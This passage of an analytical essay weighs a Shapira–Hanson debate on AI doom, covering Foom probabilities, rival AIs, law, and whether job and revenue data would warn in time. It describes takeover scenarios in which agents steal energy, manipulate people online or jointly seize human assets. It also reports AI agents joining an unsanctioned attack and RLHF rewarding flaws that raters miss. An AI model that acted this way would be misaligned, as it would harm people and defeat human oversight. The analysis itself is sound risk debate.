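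Shapira relies on the difficulty of alignment. He asked whether it worried Hanson that OpenAI and Anthropic admit that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, will not be enough for a superintelligence. Hanson was not worried, because he thought any firm whose product some people consider risky would say it was concerned. That is a reason to discount the companies' statements, but Shapira's technical point that a person cannot usefully rate a giant piece of code that only the AI understands doesn't depend on them.

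Correlation can help Shapira's case only up to a point, because all seven steps together can't be more likely than the least likely step alone. If Hanson puts the runaway improvement by itself below 1%, the total stays below 1% however likely the other steps are to follow from it. In his 2023 essay, Hanson argued that very sudden technical advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project are each rare, and that one with all three features would be rarer still. A reader of the essay thought that sudden and broad advances probably go together, because an AI able to improve itself would also progress fast.

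Shapira's reversed conjunction does contain the good point that the list covers one system while the world will build many. If 50 systems each had an independent 0.8% chance of causing doom, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 32%. The true figure would be lower because the systems would not be independent. Whether AIs tend to develop goals of their own depends largely on the technology they all share. But a small chance for each system could still mean a much larger one for the world.

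### Rival AIs and corporations

In Shapira's own scenario, a business owner asks a future model, which Shapira called GPT-10, how to make more money. The model writes a script, and the owner runs it. The script creates more agents, gets the energy it needs by any means, including theft, and wins people over across the internet. This isn't what the owner really wanted, but by then nobody can stop it. The scenario requires only one person to run such a script.

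Hanson could not see why this would be worse than what happens now. Businesses already hire consultants who sometimes give bad advice, and some projects go wrong. He argued that AI agents would need people to approve their budgets and powers. Some people would approve foolishly, but everyone else would have AIs protecting them. Shapira thought approval would mean little if it were just a key press. When he described an AI that manipulated everybody online at once, Hanson said this might work if there were only one such AI, but not with "billions of them at similar levels".

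Hanson did predict in the Quillette essay that AIs would collect agency rents, the economists' term for what managers gain at the owners' expense because the owners cannot see everything they do. He added that economic research does not support the fear that these rents grow with the gap in intelligence. But that research concerns people managing things for other people, so it cannot have covered a gap as large as the one Shapira has in mind.

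Hanson's favourite comparison is with corporations. They far outclass any one customer at marketing and product design, and they constantly try to trick people into bad purchases and bad jobs, yet people live well among them because corporations compete with one another. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast conversation (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he had already called firms "superintelligences" that improve only slowly. Shapira wrote in response that corporations are only mildly superintelligent, because they are limited by how many employees they have and how good those employees' brains are. The AI he worries about could copy itself a billion times, with each copy much better than the best human at everything.

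A further difference, which would matter even if the gap were modest, is that shops need their customers, while AIs might not need people. Competition protects people whom the competitors need. Rival shops keep Walmart in check by offering its customers a better deal, because they all want the customers' money. AIs that no longer needed human money or labour could compete fiercely with one another and have no such reason to treat people well.

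Whether rival AIs will be at similar levels is partly an empirical question. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one guide to how fast abilities spread beyond the leading companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days they took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, found an average lag of four months since January.

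Other measures give longer lags. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

Even the longest of these lags is under a year, which fits Hanson's picture much better than one of a lone project far ahead of the world. But the figures cover only models that companies have released, so they would miss a lead inside a company. A lag of a few months also matters more when everything moves faster. Hanson's own forecast is of an economy that doubles every two months. If a company grew at that rate but ran three months behind an otherwise equal rival, the rival would be nearly three times its size. At eight months behind, the rival would be 16 times its size.

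The spread of abilities also gives more people the means to start something harmful, as Shapira's scenario requires. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October report in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. Billions of AIs would not necessarily be billions of rivals, because copies of the same model share their training and may well want the same things. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* noted that there are only three to five major web browser engines, search engines and smartphone families, and expected one AI to take at least 40% of the market.

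### Law

Hanson does not think people need AIs to share their values. A traveller judging whether a country is safe looks at its crime rate and laws rather than its inhabitants' morals. He therefore wants humans and AIs to use the same courts, banks and political institutions. He fears that if people treat AIs as a separate category and build separate systems for them, the AIs will have fewer ties to humans and less to lose by disrupting them. In the 2008 article, he observed that nobody expects short people to murder tall people in their sleep, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry with each other. Wars, he wrote, happen between groups that live largely apart.

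Shapira asked about his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson said that people do have to look out for sudden changes in law, and that someone planning to retire to a country needs a longer forecast than someone visiting for a week. Even in 1935, he said, a week's trip to Germany might have been all right. Shapira didn't dispute this during the debate, but objected in his analysis that Hanson had missed the point of the comparison, in which Poland stood for the whole world under AI and people had nowhere else to go. Shapira argued that a weak group keeps its rights only as long as the stronger group allows, and he expected the imbalance between AI and humanity to be greater than in any human civil war.

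Shapira is right about this, and German history is stronger evidence than his own example. German Jews had shared courts, schools and businesses with their neighbours for generations when the government stripped them of citizenship in 1935. Those shared institutions did not prevent the separation once the people who controlled them wanted it, though Hanson could say that the separation came before the killing, just as he warns.

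Hanson's better argument is that fear keeps the strong from robbing the weak. In the Quillette essay he wrote that working adults could try to kill all the retired people and take their property, but that altruism is not the main thing stopping them. They fear punishment, and anyone who starts such a "grabby" revolution should fear becoming the target of the next one. The same fear could restrain AIs if they see an attack on humans as a precedent for attacks on one another. They might not, since people have taken land from other animals for thousands of years without concluding that their own property was at risk.

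Hanson also concedes in the essay that a coalition of many AIs and their allies might seize human assets, and that most humans might then die. The seven-step calculation does not cover such a revolution, which could happen without runaway improvement in one system and even if rival AIs exist. Hanson's argument against it is that many AIs would find it hard to coordinate. In August 2026, METR found that many AI agents had joined in an unsanctioned attack. Agents from competing developers, with different training and owners, might be less willing to join forces, but Hanson's estimate holds only if they are far less willing.

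## Whether economic data would give warning in time

The second crux Shapira named is whether figures on jobs and revenue will warn of dangerous AI early enough for people to respond. Hanson expects they will, but Shapira thinks they will come too late, unless the early signs visible in 2024 already count as a warning.

### Two measures of progress

Hanson's preferred measure is the share of jobs that AI can do more cost-effectively than people. Extrapolating from the slow growth of that share, he thought AGI could be a hundred years away. When Shapira asked whether people might still do some jobs better than machines in 2100, Hanson said this was "not at all crazy".

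Hanson had given AI Impacts a similar estimate in 2019, of at least a century and perhaps several. AI researchers tended to say 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted their estimates because they changed with the question. In one survey, researchers gave dates about twice as far off for most people losing their jobs as for computers being able to do almost everything. Hanson thought this was inconsistent because computers that can do everything more cheaply will presumably get the work. His objection is odd given his view that diffusion usually matters more than invention. Firms take years to adopt a technology that already works, so the two dates ought to differ.

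Shapira instead tracks the breadth and depth of AI's abilities. He admitted that Waymo's driverless cars might not be displacing many drivers, but said they could handle the whole San Francisco Bay Area. Both observations still hold. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That makes the cars five to six times safer on that measure, not ten times as Shapira had believed. They were giving more than half a million rides a week. If a driver gives two rides an hour and works 40 hours a week, that is the work of about 6,000 people, too few to notice in the employment figures of a country with roughly 160 million workers.

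Hanson's measure also combines two quantities. He first asked when AI would be *able* to do most jobs at a competitive price, then what percentage of the economy it *takes*. AI's ability could rise a long way before its share of the economy does. When Shapira urged him to watch optimization power instead, Hanson replied that he would need a theory of why something would happen that his own measure would miss. That is fair, because one could track countless other things.

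### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson told interviewers in 2019 that it was too early to work on AI risk, and compared it to having people in the year 1000 work on nuclear war or social media addiction. He accepted an exception if AI could arrive all at once, in any year. If the average wait were 200 years, the chance of its arriving next year would be 1 in 200, which Hanson agreed is high enough to justify starting now. But if progress comes in many small steps, the arrival date will fall fairly close to the average, and the chance of AI arriving next year is far smaller.

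The reasoning is sound, but what follows from it depends on how far away AGI is. Hanson judged this partly by asking what experienced AI researchers thought, and said he would be very surprised if any of them claimed to be almost there. Shapira said in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* that by the second half of 2025, forecasts on the site Metaculus put AGI at 2031 or 2032. If AGI is that close, even someone who expects smooth progress should start work now.

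Hanson made his case most fully in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that a taxi firm would quickly notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to waiting passengers. An AI that ran a whole firm or army might stop answering to its owners, but owners already face that danger from human managers, and the usual protections mostly work. If a runaway system could hurt bystanders, Hanson would require its operator to carry liability insurance. Insurance works much better for car or plane crashes than for extinction, after which nobody could claim or pay. Hanson could answer that extinction requires Foom, which he thinks very unlikely, but then his case for waiting depends on that judgement and the insurance adds little to it.

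In the debate, Hanson said that people control most technologies by testing concrete versions and collecting statistics on what goes wrong, and that AI was still too far away for this. The claim about AI now looks wrong. In 2022 he could write that no machine learning system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup", but the unsanctioned attack by AI agents that METR investigated in 2026 is the kind of concrete failure he wanted to wait for. By his own policy, serious work on controlling AI should have begun by now, regardless of what is happening to jobs.

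Shapira asked Hanson what event or warning shot would make him worry about rapid extinction. Hanson said he would mainly watch the automation of jobs. He said that if machines began taking over job tasks substantially faster, revenue should also rise for the companies that supply the automation and its infrastructure. If he saw that deviation from trend, he would look more closely at where it was happening and how fast it was accelerating. He gave no numbers, and he did not say that the signal should stop anything, since he still expected that people would mostly have to wait for concrete systems and test them.

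Hanson was confident that he would have time to notice the next acceleration. He said past accelerations were visible while they were happening, and the next would take something like five years rather than happen "on one weekend." In 2023 he had said roughly a decade.

### The tiger analogy

Shapira tested this confidence by asking what Hanson's method would have predicted a million years ago about the power humans now have. Hanson said that a careful observer could have seen early humans spreading innovations faster than other animals did, and could have predicted an acceleration, though perhaps not its distinct steps. But he conceded that even after human growth sped up, each doubling took about a quarter of a million years, and that an observer who tracked all mammals together, or whole continents, might have missed the acceleration. He said this was why he watches jobs, since he is less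 likely to miss the change if he tracks what he cares about.

Tracking an outcome shows when it happens, but getting warning of it requires tracking something that changes earlier. Hanson's long history suggests that the established measure is often the wrong one to track. He used brain size for the time before humans and genome size for the time before brains, because in hindsight those trends led to the next transition. An observer at the time would have had no obvious reason to choose them. Hanson offered to drop the earlier periods and keep only world product, but that leaves three eras and therefore only two transitions to learn from.

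In his analysis, Shapira used an analogy with tigers, thinking of the Tasmanian tiger, which people had hunted to extinction by 1936. If a tiger species saw the human economy start to double faster in the late 1700s, it would have a few decades to respond. But species adapt through the selection of genes, over hundreds of thousands of years, so Shapira said the tigers would react a thousand times too slowly (his own figures imply several thousand). Their only chance would have been to act when humans were small bands telling stories around a fire, before any growth figure looked alarming. Shapira thinks people are now in the tigers' position, and that the equivalent early stage for AI was deep learning in the 2010s, or even the first electronic computers in the 1950s. He pointed out that the British mathematician I. J. Good had seen the possibility of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s.

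Hanson never had the chance to answer the tiger version, but in the debate he answered a similar version, in which humans broke out of the ecosystem that had kept every other species in check. He replied that other species were very poor at monitoring and coordinating, and that they had no councils to watch for cyber attacks and no central bureau to receive reports of crimes.

This makes the thousandfold gap irrelevant, because people respond through laws and engineering rather than genetic change. Whether they respond in time depends on how long institutions take compared with the AI transition. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to apply later. A response at that speed would barely fit into Hanson's five years if lawmakers began at the first sign of trouble, and would not fit into the single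 year in which Shapira thinks optimization power could rise far above the human level. So the analogy shows only what follows if Shapira is right about speed, and cannot settle how much time there will be.

A smaller point still holds. An exponential process is easiest to stop when it looks least threatening, and even people who can monitor and coordinate tend to act late. Shapira mentioned the attempt to stop COVID by having everyone stay at home for two weeks. The Tasmanian tiger is a better example than he seems to have realised. Tasmania's government had everything Hanson says the animals lacked, but it gave the species legal protection only 59 days before the last known one died in a zoo. The people of Tasmania had far less at stake than the tigers, though, and might have moved faster to save themselves.

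### Whether tests would reveal the problem

Waiting for concrete systems also assumes that tests will reveal their flaws. Shapira's objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that people cannot usefully rate work they do not understand, applies here too. Hanson discounted the companies' doubts about the method but never gave his view of the technical problem.

Shapira guessed that Hanson, if pressed, would have said that people could add to RLHF or find an iterative process that made each version of AI good enough. Hanson did not say this, but it resembles his general advice.

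Iteration works when people can tell a bad version from a good one. When a driverless car misjudges a junction and crashes, engineers can study the wreckage. But if a rater unknowingly approves a flaw in code he cannot follow, there is no visible failure, and training rewards the model for the flaw. A failure of RLHF would therefore remove some of the evidence that Hanson is waiting for. People can also run the code, and one LessWrong commenter proposed using GPT-9 agents to help assess GPT-10 before its release. But nobody has shown that such checks would work on a system far more capable than the people and machines checking it.

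### The indicators in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index is a good test of the first part of Hanson's measure, what AI can do. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. This sixteenfold rise in 13 months is a substantial uptick.

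However, the uptick is in AI's ability to do one kind of work, which a person can do alone at a computer. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that building ever more complex benchmarks is a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Its example is GDPval, for which OpenAI hired hundreds of experts to write realistic tasks. The Remote Labor Index should be a better guide than most benchmarks because it uses projects that clients had paid for, but it does not measure how many clients have switched to AI.

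The employment figures are much harder to interpret. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from employers not hiring, as one would expect early in a gradual automation. The shortfall amounts to about 1% of American employment, and the two organisations named AI only as a possible cause.

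Other studies have found conflicting results. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites a Stanford study that found a 13% decline in the early-career jobs most exposed to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022. ChatGPT wasn't released until November 30 of that year, so something else must have started the fall. The Brookings review also cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), who found that unemployment had risen less among workers in the more exposed occupations.

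Evidence from inside firms is even less alarming. Noahpinion's *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take…* reports a survey in which 44% of firms using AI said it supplemented work an employee already did. Only 10% said it had performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it did something nobody had been doing. The post also discusses Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), who found that companies adopting more AI tend to hire people, including for entry-level jobs. Jobs could still be lost overall, because growing companies may adopt AI sooner and also take customers from rivals, who then stop hiring. But the finding is not what one would expect if AI were replacing workers on a large scale.

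Revenue gives a clearer signal. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts growth in 2025 at around 200–300% for OpenAI and 800% for Anthropic. The growth rate of fast-growing software companies usually falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles, and growth above 100% a year is almost unprecedented for a company already taking in several billion dollars. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $44 billion a year by May 2026, when Shapira discussed its finances in *Anthropic's New Hire Should Worry*. The latest news is more mixed, with Fortune reporting in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion and had barely changed in two months.

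Revenue also leaves out much of the value consumers get from AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, up 54% in a year. Most of the tools were free or nearly free.

None of this has yet changed the growth rate of the whole economy. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of about 3% for 2026, an ordinary rate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, summarised a paper that explains how explosive growth in one industry can be hard to see in economic data. Its economists estimated that the "AI economy" in the United States was worth about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the country's output, but was growing at roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. The adjustment counts how much more AI can do for each dollar, so output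 can rise 27-fold while spending rises far less. National accounts that miss the improvement mostly record the spending. Shapira's measure closely resembles the quality-adjusted figure, while Hanson's closely resembles the unadjusted one.

The spending figure could still give some warning. If it tripled every year, $250 billion would grow to half the size of the present American economy in a little under four years, which nobody could overlook. But in Shapira's scenario the danger could grow without any sales, because a company could keep its best system for its own research, where AI agents already do part of the work.

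Hanson's condition is therefore half met. The suppliers' revenue has clearly departed from trend. An uptick in the automation of jobs is plausible, but the studies conflict, and high interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could explain much of the largest estimate of missing jobs. Hanson never said how big an uptick he would need, but he promised to look more closely if he saw one, and the figures already justify a closer look. He does not appear to have replied to Shapira's analysis, so it is unclear whether he would agree.

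### Shapira's later forecasts

Shapira admits that his own record with employment data is poor. In 2023, friends told him that their companies had laid people off because of chatbots. He extrapolated from these reports and forecast that the American unemployment rate, then about 4%, would rise by at least two percentage points by the middle of 2025, but it hardly moved. Shapira said he would "double down" and extend the forecast by two years, then conceded that it might take as many as five. In March 2026, he released an interview titled "I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job" (Shapira, 2026).

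Moving a deadline without changing the reasoning behind it is bad forecasting. In 2019 Hanson worried that early alarms about AI would teach the public to ignore later ones, and a missed forecast like this can only make that more likely. But the miss is awkward for Hanson too. AI improved enormously between 2023 and 2025, and the unemployment rate did not reflect it. Shapira was wrong about how quickly employers would act on what AI could do. But if AI can improve that much without affecting employment, then employment is a poor early warning, as Shapira had argued.

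The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, treats AI's effect on jobs and the risk of AI doom as separate questions. He doubts that AI is taking people's jobs, but he returned to Doom Debates in March 2026 to explain why his P(doom) had risen tenfold.

In 2025, Shapira put his P(doom) at 50% by 2040. In about June 2026, his *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* put it at 50% by 2050, with a 10% chance of Foom within the next year or two. By doom he meant the permanent loss of more than 99% of the future's value. The ten-year shift probably means little, because he said he would not dispute any double-digit estimate and uses 50% partly to show how overconfident he finds figures such as 0.01%. Hanson's "below 1%" is still well outside the range Shapira considers sane.

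In the same interview, Shapira called his economic forecast the "Icarus curve", in which life keeps getting better as AI improves, until AI becomes better than people at steering events and everything collapses. He said that nobody could extrapolate to that point from the earlier part of the curve. If so, growth figures would look equally good before a catastrophe and before a safe boom. Good economic news would then not count against Shapira's view, but he also could not treat record revenues or lost jobs as signs of doom.

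Shapira says his hypothesis starts to break if AIs can run very large projects, such as a space programme, better than the best people can, and no doom follows. Assuming that such AIs exist, he puts P(doom) at about 75%. This test comes at least as late as Hanson's, because Shapira expects people to have lost control by the time anyone can read the result. An earlier test could draw on his remark that the AIs of mid-2026 still stalled and needed a person to give them the next instruction. Researchers can now measure how much of a long project an AI finishes before it stalls, and the Remote Labor Index already comes close to doing so.
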